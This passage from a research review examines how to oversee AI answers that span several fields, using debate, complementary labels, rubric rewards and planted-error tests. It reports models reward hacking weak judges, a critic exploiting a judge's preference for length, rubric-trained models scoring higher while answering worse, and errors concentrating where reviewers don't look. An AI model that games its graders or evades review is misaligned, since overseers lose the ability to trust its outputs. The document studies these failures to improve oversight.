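| Carro and colleagues, people | Non-experts, from a total of 507 in five experiments | Knowledge of ten little-known technologies | 48.8% right | 57.6% right |
| Carro and colleagues, AI | Claude Sonnet 4 | Very little, since it got about 85% right unaided | 76.6% right | 79.0% right |
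| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models in five pairings | Skill at hard programming and logic problems | Baseline | Better in three pairings, no difference in two |
| Kenton and colleagues | One weaker AI model | The mathematical skill that the stronger model gained in training | Trained model reached 72.6% | Trained model reached 74.7% |

The first four rows compare debate with a single AI adviser. Kenton and colleagues instead compared training with and without a critic, and their percentages measure how well the trained model solved problems.

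### Whether debate helps people

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser, each lasting about 11 minutes. GPT-4o played all the AI roles, and participants could question it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over the adviser was about 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was under five points and could have been due to chance.

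Debate mainly stopped people from abandoning correct beliefs. With a single adviser, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% after a debate.

The comparison puts the adviser at a disadvantage, however, because it had to argue for a randomly chosen side. People were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If those rates stayed the same, people would be as accurate with an adviser that argued for the truth just over 70% of the time as they were with debate, since 0.84 × 0.70 + 0.37 × 0.30 is about 0.70. Many AI systems would argue for the truth more often than that on factual claims if they could choose their side. Debate's advantage is that the overseer doesn't need to know how often the adviser is right.

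Carro and colleagues asked people about subjects such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But judging from the percentages, only about 92 people read these debates and 80 had the adviser. The debate group started below chance, so some of its improvement may be a return to the average. A group that size guessing at random would score 57.6% or better about 9% of the time, and the nine-point lead over the adviser group could also easily be luck.

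A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% of the questions right before it read any debate. An overseer would have done much better by accepting its answers than by relying on people who had read a debate. Recchia and colleagues found the same problem in their work on confirmation bias, where no assisted group beat the model alone. Debate might still help on questions where the AI system is deceptive or often wrong, but neither human study tested that.

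How people combined their judgements also mattered. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. If the pattern holds for her questions, an overseer might let such confident judges settle easy claims and send the rest to specialists.

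### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer to the single adviser. The stronger model wrote its own solution and argued for it, and the critic could agree or disagree. The weaker judge saw the problem and the solution, and the researchers scored how well the judge identified both right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, although one of these gains fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

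They found that the successful pairings differed from the failures in two ways: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge independently checked the work in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one, because it mostly summarised the critic's view. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests why specialists are still useful in a debate. A neurologist can check a critic's claim about a drug that a lawyer may only be able to repeat.

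The critic's opening objection produced almost all the benefit, and the rebuttals added little. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it saw the rest of the exchange.

AI judges did less well in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. In panels of seven copies of one model, members who disagreed with the majority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The copies seem to have given way to the majority whether or not it was right.

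Debate may be more useful during training than for a single verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The critic raised that peak by only about two points, but training on the correct answers would have raised it by less than five.

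The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but also prevented the critic from making more complicated points. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

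None of these studies assigned different claims to judges from different fields. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. grouped people by what they already believed, and every judge ruled on the whole claim under debate. The experiments therefore don't show whether a critic can direct a claim to the right specialist, or whether two specialists can judge the step that connects their fields.

### Sending each objection to the right person

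An overseer who wants to try debate with a panel needs a rule for who answers each kind of objection.

| What the critic objects to | Example from the stroke trial | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| An end claim is false | The log doesn't show when staff first phoned | A specialist in that field, here the statistician |
| True sub-claims don't support the conclusion | A six-hour window doesn't show that doctors "must" act before a relative arrives | The lawyer and the neurologist together |
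| The answer leaves something out | It never mentions how long recruitment would take | The generalist who keeps the list, then the relevant specialist |
| Some step is wrong, but the critic can't say which | The hospitals' figures don't match the national registry | A statistician, who first checks the registry and then decides how many hospitals to sample |

Running a separate debate on each of the twenty sub-questions is probably better than running one debate on the whole answer. The critic then has to attack every condition, so the review depends less on the critic's guess about which one is weakest. Even if each sub-question had 625 end claims, the specialists would check only about twenty of the 12,500 claims, plus the joining steps that need expertise from two fields.

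If rebuttals help people as little as they helped AI judges, the critic's objections alone would be enough. The critic would write its best objection to each of the twenty answers in about 150 words, and the overseer would send each objection to the person listed in the table. The review board would still have to find and document every condition itself, as the regulation requires, but it would know where to look most carefully.

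## Training and evaluating AI systems on partial judgements

A panel can review one answer carefully, but training a model or measuring its accuracy requires judgements on thousands of answers. A developer therefore has to combine many partial judgements into a score. She can ask specialists which options they can rule out and use their responses to estimate the model's accuracy. She can also have specialists list what a good answer must contain, then have an AI system check answers against the list.

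### Estimating accuracy from ruled-out options

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness is not a heart disease. A judgement like this is a complementary label, because it identifies a wrong option without identifying the right one. Yin and colleagues use complementary labels in a method they call partitioned human supervision. It applies to multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different field, and works like this:

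1. A computer picks one of the *K* options at random.
2. The specialist responsible for that option says whether it is the right answer.
3. A "yes" gives the overseer a full label, since she now knows the answer. A "no" gives her a complementary label.
4. For each complementary label, she records whether the model's answer avoided the ruled-out option.

Let *q* be the share of ruled-out options that the model avoided. This share is higher than the model's accuracy, *A*, because wrong answers often avoid the ruled-out option by luck. If the model picks a wrong option, the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones, so the model avoids the ruled-out one with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). A right answer always avoids it. Therefore

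*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose each question has four options, and a model avoided the ruled-out option in 90% of 300 complementary labels. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%. A model that was always wrong would still avoid about 67% of the ruled-out options.

The estimate's variance is (*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of complementary labels. In this example, the standard error is about 0.052, compared with 0.026 for 300 full labels. To match the precision of full labels, the overseer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many complementary labels, which is about 3.9 times here, or nearly 1,160 labels.

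The specialists' "yes" answers reduce the number of answers needed. With four options, 400 questions produce about 100 full labels and 300 complementary ones. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates by weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance, which lowers the standard error to about 0.034. The 400 yes-or-no answers from people who each know one field therefore give about the same precision as 180 full labels from somebody who knows all four.

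The random choice in the first step is essential. If the overseer sent each question to the specialist whose field looked most relevant, the ruled-out options would tend to be wrong answers that models often choose. Suppose that when the model is wrong, it picks the ruled-out option half the time instead of a third. Then *q* falls to 0.85 and the estimated accuracy to 55%, although the model is still right 70% of the time. If specialists ruled out only options that no model would choose, every model would appear to be 100% accurate.

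Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate, though Yin and colleagues don't calculate by how much. Of 400 questions, about 100 go to the specialist whose option is right. If these specialists wrongly say "no" 10% of the time, the overseer has 310 ruled-out options, ten of which are correct. A model that is right 70% of the time avoids 270 of the 300 wrong options but only three of the ten correct ones. This makes *q* 273/310, or 0.881, and the estimated accuracy about 64%. The estimate is six points too low because the model disagrees with the specialists' mistakes, and training on these labels would penalise it for some right answers.

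### Results with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts, where the options were categories of disease, and on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to identify which of 16 industries a company belonged to. They ran the financial test twice, once with 496 reports and once with 3,269. The table shows the estimated accuracy and its typical standard error in percentage points.

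| Questions | Full labels only | Complementary labels only | Both, weighted by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |
| Financial reports (496) | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| Financial reports (3,269) | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |

The method worked well on the medical abstracts, but on the financial reports, ruling out one industry of 16 gave very little information. With one specialist's answer per report, 496 reports yield about 31 full labels and 465 complementary ones. The full labels gave a more precise estimate than the complementary ones. At an accuracy of 22%, one full label is as informative as about 66 complementary labels. The method is therefore much more useful for a few broad fields than for many narrow ones, and it works best when the model is already fairly accurate.

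Complementary labels can also guide improvements to an AI system. Yin and colleagues used two programs, ADAS and AFlow, that search for better ways to organise a language model's work, such as having it list the medical principles in an abstract before it chooses a disease. These programs normally need correct answers to score each arrangement. Using complementary labels instead, both found arrangements that outperformed human-designed ones on medical abstracts, mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

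The comparison doesn't show how much better the programs would have done with correct answers. Yin and colleagues also ran each program with *q* as the score and with the accuracy calculated from *q*, and reported the better result. On the medical abstracts, ADAS reached 67.8% with the calculated accuracy and 61.6% with *q*, while on the science questions *q* did better, by 47.2% to 42.4%. They attribute this to extra noise in the calculated accuracy. But converting *q* to accuracy never changes which of two arrangements scores higher on the same labels, so the differences may come from how the programs respond to the size of a score, or from luck.

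### When ruling out options doesn't help

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in these experiments by generating labels from known answers, so these specialists were always right and always gave a verdict. They acknowledge that real specialists may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap.

The method also requires a multiple-choice question with one right option. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could take this form. When a software service fails, for example, each engineer could say whether the fault lies in their own component. But two components can each work as designed and still fail together because they use different units. Every engineer would then correctly say "no", and nobody would find the fault.

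The stroke trial has the same difficulty. An overseer could ask which condition the trial fails, but it might fail two or none. No specialist is responsible for the option "none" or for a conflict between the therapeutic window and the wait for relatives. Overseers can use partitioned supervision to establish which field an answer belongs to, but not to judge an answer that combines several fields.

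### Turning specialists' criteria into a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer, usually written by specialists. It suits long answers that draw on several fields, because each specialist can contribute criteria without judging the whole answer. One example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which covers 5,000 health conversations and which 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The survey also reports that, despite good average scores, models' worst-case performance was about a third lower and their behaviour in emergencies was unreliable.

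HealthBench was designed for evaluation, but developers can also train on rubrics. A typical method has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. A computer converts these verdicts into a score.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The usual score, or reward, is a weighted sum,

*R* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*m*</sub>*s*<sub>*m*</sub>) / (sum of the positive weights),

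where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the criterion's weight. Negative weights penalise faults, and scores below zero count as zero. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training on questions with known answers is a special case, with "matches the known answer" as the only criterion.

Developers can also combine rubrics with direct checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which rewards based on both worked better than rewards based on either alone. In the stroke trial, a computer could check the sample-size calculation while a rubric covered the rest.

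A serious weakness of the weighted sum is that several lower-weighted items can together outweigh the main decision. Suppose a rubric for the stroke trial gives 10 points for correctly deciding whether doctors must act before a relative arrives, and 3 points each for mentioning the community consultation, public disclosure, the data monitoring committee, the sponsor's separate application and the duty to inform relatives afterwards. Training would then favour an answer that gets the decision wrong but mentions all five items, which scores 15 out of 25, over one that gets the decision right but mentions none of them, which scores 10.

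### How far graders agree

The most detailed evidence on agreement comes from law and finance. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria for *PRBench*. Each criterion had a weight from −10 to 10 and had to test only one thing. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

Applying the criteria was harder. Two experts who graded the same answers agreed with a kappa of 0.59, which means they agreed on about 80% of the criteria if they would agree on half by chance. The best AI judges agreed with the experts about as well (kappa 0.60). An AI judge can therefore replace a second expert at this task without much loss, but neither is very reliable on a single criterion.

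In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge's grades and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.63. This was still far below the 0.97 correlation between the lead expert's grades and those of human graders who used the rubric.

The evidence on legal grading is less complete. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading of legal answers, found that several rubric benchmarks report how well AI judges agree with each other but not how well they agree with people. Agreement between AI judges doesn't show that their grades are correct, because they can share mistakes. Other benchmarks publish no agreement figures, and one tested its grading on only three answers, all of which had passed.

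AI systems can write rubrics more cheaply than specialists can, but the results are mixed. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared expert-written rubrics with ones that an AI system had generated with expert guidance. A majority of the analysts preferred the experts' rubric for only five of 45 questions. But when *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) tested several methods of generating rubrics for HealthBench, the methods recovered only about 15% of the criteria in the human-written rubrics. The financial analysts judged how good the rubrics looked, which may not show whether criteria were missing.

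### Whether any rubric scores how the fields fit together

None of these rubric sets clearly tests whether an answer connects several fields correctly. *ProfBench* (2025), for example, covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, but each task belongs to only one of them. In *Xpertbench* (2026), at least one more expert reviews each rubric, but that expert comes from the same field. Akyürek and colleagues likewise had professionals write only about topics they knew. Keeping experts to their own fields is a sensible way to get accurate criteria, but it means nobody has the job of writing criteria that span several fields.

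Two rubric sets come closer. *PRBench* has a category for applying the law to the facts, which resembles the joint sub-question of whether existing stroke treatments are "unsatisfactory". But a lawyer can usually write such a criterion alone if the question supplies the facts, whereas in the stroke trial the medical facts are in dispute. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) scores research reports on six aspects of quality, including synthesis, but a report can synthesise papers that all come from the same field.

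Requiring each criterion to test only one thing can make this gap worse. Suppose a neurologist writes "states how the drug's benefit changes over time" and a statistician writes "states how fast the hospital reaches relatives". An answer can meet both criteria without comparing the two. *FinProBench* (2026) avoids splitting every criterion into single facts, though mainly because this would produce rubrics with more than 1,000 items for complex financial tasks.

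A panel could add a joint criterion, such as "compares the drug's benefit over time with the hospital's contact times". AI judges are often too generous with such criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases where an AI judge had credited a criterion during training but three stronger models all disagreed. In 33% of cases, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 21%, the answer only addressed the right topic. Such a judge might give full credit to any answer that mentions both the drug's window and the patients' relatives, even if it never makes the comparison.

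A criterion that states the conclusion is safer, for example "says that the consent condition is doubtful for patients whose relatives usually arrive within two hours". The neurologist and the lawyer then have to settle the point before they can write the criterion.

### How training moves errors to the parts nobody scores

Training on an incomplete rubric leaves a larger share of a model's errors in the parts the rubric omits, even if those parts get no worse. Suppose a model makes ten errors in every hundred answers, five in parts that specialists score and five in parts that nobody scores. If training removes four of the errors in the scored parts, specialists see errors fall by 80%, but the total falls by only 40%, and five of the remaining six errors are in the unscored parts.

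Training can also make the unscored parts of an answer worse. One answer about the stroke trial might use 300 words to explain how the six-hour window conflicts with the two-hour wait for relatives, while another might use the same space to mention three more rubric items. If nothing in the rubric covers the conflict, the second answer scores higher and the model learns to write more like it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found evidence of this in medicine and science. They trained language models with rubrics from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with machine-generated rubrics, and compared a weak AI judge with a strong one. During medical training with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Using the strong judge avoided much of this problem, as the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

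Using a strong judge did not solve the problem of an incomplete rubric. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, the three stronger models compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

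Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, and less than 9% to those that required it to be correct or to avoid a fault. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, while its score on the others fell slightly. Specialists can list what an answer should mention far more easily than they can list all the ways it could mislead. Even in HealthBench's human-written rubrics, about 76% of the weight rewards including something.

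The two changes happened together, but these results don't show that one caused the other. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, and AI systems made all the comparisons.

### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives stronger evidence about causes because it kept the criteria the same and changed only how they were combined into a reward. The researchers trained a small language model on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness was its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

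| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria, in groups that count only if every criterion holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| The same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its points | 35.0 | 36.8 |

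The weighted sum raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote answers four times as long and sometimes buried the most important advice. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers barely helped, but grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss.

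Grouping changes how much each criterion is worth, because meeting a criterion earns points only if the rest of the group is also met, whereas in a weighted sum it always earns the same points. Suppose a group has four criteria, and the model meets each of three easy ones 90% of the time but makes the crucial decision correctly only 10% of the time. If these are independent, going from never meeting one of the easy criteria to always meeting it raises the expected score by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8% of the group's points. The same change for the crucial decision raises it by 0.9³, or about 73%.

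This suits the stroke trial, where every legal condition must hold, but putting all the criteria into one group would make training very slow. If a model met each of twenty independent conditions 70% of the time, fewer than one answer in a thousand would meet them all. Almost every answer would score zero, leaving no differences in score to learn from. The researchers saw a milder form of this when they put all the criteria into one group, and every answer to a question received the same reward in about two-thirds of cases.

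No reward in the table brought appropriateness back to its original level. Training the model to imitate example answers did better, raising appropriateness to 66.3, but it made the model worse at graduate-level science questions. For a cross-field question, someone would also have to verify that the example answers were good.

The damage depended on the subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue but rose in writing. These measurements are uncertain because they came from AI judges. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the original model in 1% of cases and the other in 90%. This disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about the comparisons by Mahmoud and colleagues, although their three judges agreed that overall quality had fallen.

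### Checking a rubric before training on it

A developer can find some of a rubric's gaps without training a model. In the same study, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all.

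For the stroke trial, a panel could take a good answer and make edits like these:

- delete the comparison between the drug's window and the wait for relatives;
- use a six-hour window in the medical section and a three-hour window in the consent section;
- keep both recruitment times but remove the argument about whether the trial is practicable;
- add a paragraph that lists five duties without applying them to the trial.

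The first three edits should lower the score substantially, and the last should not raise it. If removing the comparison lowers the score by only a point or two, the neurologist and the lawyer need to write a joint criterion or put their existing criteria into one group. These edits test only connections a panel member has already noticed, so it is worth asking someone who had no part in writing the rubric to suggest a few more.

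Researchers have also proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts the rubric during training in response to the model's answers. Another option is to add a critic, as Kenton and colleagues did.

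Mahmoud and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop training by measuring how likely the model is to write rubric-guided answers when it can't see the rubric. In their experiments, this measure stopped improving at around the same time as the score from the three stronger models, even when the weak judge's scores were still rising. But it uses the same rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. A panel could instead keep some joint criteria out of training and regularly score the model on them. If those scores fall while the training reward rises, the developer should stop and revise the rubric.

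## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

An overseer who has set up a panel still doesn't know how many errors it misses, because the right answers to cross-field questions generally aren't known. But she can test it in three situations where someone knows the right answer, or at least one error.

One test uses a past case whose outcome is now known. For example, an earlier emergency trial may have reported how long recruitment took and how often staff reached relatives in time. The overseer can give the panel the documents from before the trial and compare its judgements with what happened. The case should be more recent than the AI system's training data, which may otherwise include the outcome. Outcomes settle factual questions better than legal ones, since quick recruitment doesn't show that the consent waiver was lawful. They also exist only for trials that a board approved.

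Another test uses questions already answered by one of the rare people trained in both fields. A stroke physician with a law degree couldn't review thousands of answers, but she could judge thirty joint sub-questions, and her judgments could be compared with the panel's verdicts. Having two such people is better, because one may be wrong.

The overseer can also plant known errors in otherwise good answers and count how many the panel finds. This is the most flexible method because she chooses the number and kind of errors.

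### How experts built a set of flawed answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, put together five datasets of long answers in which experts had marked the errors:

- **Adversarial MedQA** has 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Its errors are the model's own. Two clinicians reviewed each answer and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on a question.
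- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a deceptive one. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them to fool a non-expert with internet access.
- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. GPT-4 put an error at a known step of each solution, and the researchers checked it by hand.
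- **Python650** has 648 programming problems. About half come with a program containing a bug that GPT-4 introduced and then failed to find. Two programmers reviewed arguments for and against each program.
- **CELS** has 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. At least two experts reviewed every sentence, and a sentence counts as flawed only if two or more objected to it.

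Experts often disagreed with each other or with the official answer. In CELS, 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%) drew an objection from only one expert, so the researchers left them out of the scoring. In the medical dataset, neither clinician chose the official answer to 97 of the 319 questions, and the researchers excluded those too. An overseer who builds her own test can expect to discard much of it.

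In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) scored several 2025 models on whether they could tell correct answers from flawed ones and whether they could identify the specific error. The first score, F1, is 1 if the model accepts every correct answer and no flawed one.

| Dataset | Best model's verdicts (F1) | Errors the best model identified | Errors human experts identified |
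|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | 69% | Not tested |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | 87% | Not tested |
| Python650, arguments with a wrong verdict | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Python650, arguments with a right verdict but faulty reasons | Not scored | 40% | 26% |
| CELS, law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS, Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS, surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

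The experts' scores may be misleadingly low because an AI judge decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and the medical figure comes from comparing one clinician with others who may also have been wrong. The experts scored lowest on arguments that reached the right verdict for bad reasons. A panel faces the same difficulty when an AI system correctly says that the hospital may enrol patients but misstates why.

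Newer models still find it easier to reject a flawed answer than to find everything wrong with it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a formal version of some mathematics differed from the original. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items. The overseer should therefore count a planted error as caught only if someone on her panel names it.

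*FindTheFlaws* doesn't test whether judges can connect several fields, and most of its errors are in what an answer says rather than in what it leaves out. Missing information seems to be harder to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting parts of it. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, including a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak only spot-checked the errors and the scoring, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

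### A planted-error test for the stroke trial

A test of the panel on the stroke trial needs to include three kinds of error, because a different part of the arrangement should catch each one.

| Kind of error | What the tester changes | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one field | Halves the number of patients needed but keeps the same smallest benefit to detect | The statistician says the number is too low |
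| At a joint sub-question | Keeps the six-hour window and the two-hour wait for relatives, but concludes that doctors must act before consent is feasible | The neurologist and the lawyer say the conclusion doesn't follow |
| Missing sub-question | Removes everything about recruitment without the waiver | Somebody says the answer never shows that the waiver is necessary |

The tester should try each joint error on specialists who aren't on the panel. If a lawyer working alone can find it, the tester should count it as an error within one field.

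To test whether the panel can catch a missing sub-question, the tester has to let the panel write its own list. If the tester hands over the twenty sub-questions from the earlier table, recruitment is already on the list, and the statistician only has to notice that the answer omits it. The tester will also need answers about several different trials, because one trial doesn't have sixty important sub-questions to leave out.

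Each copy of an answer should contain at most one planted error, since a judge who finds one will probably look harder for others. Some copies should contain none, because a panel that rejected everything would catch every planted error. Someone then has to check the panel's other objections, which may be false alarms or real errors that the tester didn't know about. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that checks research papers in both ways. It planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers to see how many the system caught, and separately reviewed 316 possible mistakes the system had flagged in papers to see how many were real.

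The judges shouldn't know which answers are part of the test. Partway through the medical dataset, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. After that, the clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, although the other clinicians' agreement rate didn't change. The overseer should mix the test answers into the panel's ordinary work and withdraw them before anyone acts on them.

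### Why the three catch rates must stay apart

Suppose the panel catches 95% of errors inside one field, 50% of errors at joint sub-questions and 15% of missing sub-questions. If the tester plants 60 errors of each kind, the panel catches 96 of 180, or 53%. If the tester instead plants 140 errors inside one field and 20 of each of the other two kinds, the same panel catches 146 of 180, or 81%. Errors inside one field are the easiest to write, so a careless tester will tend to plant too many of them and get the higher figure.

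The overseer also can't tell from a combined rate what to fix. If the panel misses errors inside one field, she can add specialists. If it misses joint errors, she can have specialists confer. If it misses whole sub-questions, she can change how the panel writes its list, since adding a second neurologist, for example, won't help much with that.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose a panel misses a share *m* of errors of one kind, and each miss is independent. The chance that it catches all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 95% confidence, the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

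*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*.

If the panel catches all 60 planted errors, *m* is 4.9%. A panel that misses one error in twenty would still catch all 60 about 4.6% of the time. To show that the miss rate is no more than 1%, the panel has to catch 299 out of 299, and if the panel misses any, the test has to be larger.

| Errors the panel misses in the test | Errors needed to show a miss rate of at most 5% | Errors needed to show a miss rate of at most 1% |
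|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 |
| One | 93 | 473 |
| Two | 124 | 628 |

These numbers apply to each kind of error separately, so showing a miss rate of at most 1% for all three kinds takes at least 897 planted errors. If three specialists each spend an hour on every planted error, the test takes about 2,700 hours of work. A developer that collects judgements on 10,000 answers might find this worthwhile. If 1,000 of those answers contain an error, 50 would be missed at a 5% miss rate and 10 at a 1% miss rate. A hospital with a single trial will have to accept a weaker guarantee or share a test with other hospitals.

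The test is less informative if the errors resemble each other. Suppose the tester plants 60 errors in copies of ten original answers, six per original. If the correlation between results from the same original is 0.2, the 60 errors give about as much information as 60/(1 + 5 × 0.2), or 30, independent ones. A perfect score then shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

### Why a good result can mislead

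Even a large test measures only how well the panel catches errors that somebody thought to plant. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect an AI system's real errors to be harder to catch. The paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some researchers want AI agents to do more of this work and then help estimate whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone and people have checked the research extensively.

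Bowkis and colleagues expect that training on human approval, like training on an incomplete rubric, will increase the share of remaining errors that reviewers miss. Repeating the same planted-error test can hide this. Suppose a model makes 90 errors of a kind that the panel catches 95% of the time and 10 of a kind that it catches 20% of the time. A planted-error test with the same mix gives a catch rate of 88%. Now suppose training removes 81 of the first kind, because the panel penalised them, and none of the second. The panel catches only about 56% of the 19 errors that remain, but repeating the old test still gives 88%. The model has improved, and fewer errors get past the panel, but the test now greatly overstates the panel's catch rate.

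An AI system's mistakes may also differ from human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not look for it and a tester might not think to plant it. Testing with the model's own past errors helps, as in the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, but only with errors that somebody found.

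Separate findings can all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. Together they look like strong evidence, but if all ten rely on one mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave, the danger is much greater than the papers suggest. Adding more papers that share the assumption doesn't help, and neither does adding more specialists who all rely on the same faulty assistant.

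In Litvak's main comparison, all eleven AI systems missed the same seven out of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, and every error had been equally hard, all eleven would have missed only about one error in 6,500. Some errors were surely harder than others, and an overseer who multiplies miss rates overlooks this. Her tests can also fail to be independent. If one person planted the missing sub-questions, chose the past cases and wrote the questions for the expert trained in both fields, the panel could pass all three tests without facing anything that person hadn't thought of.

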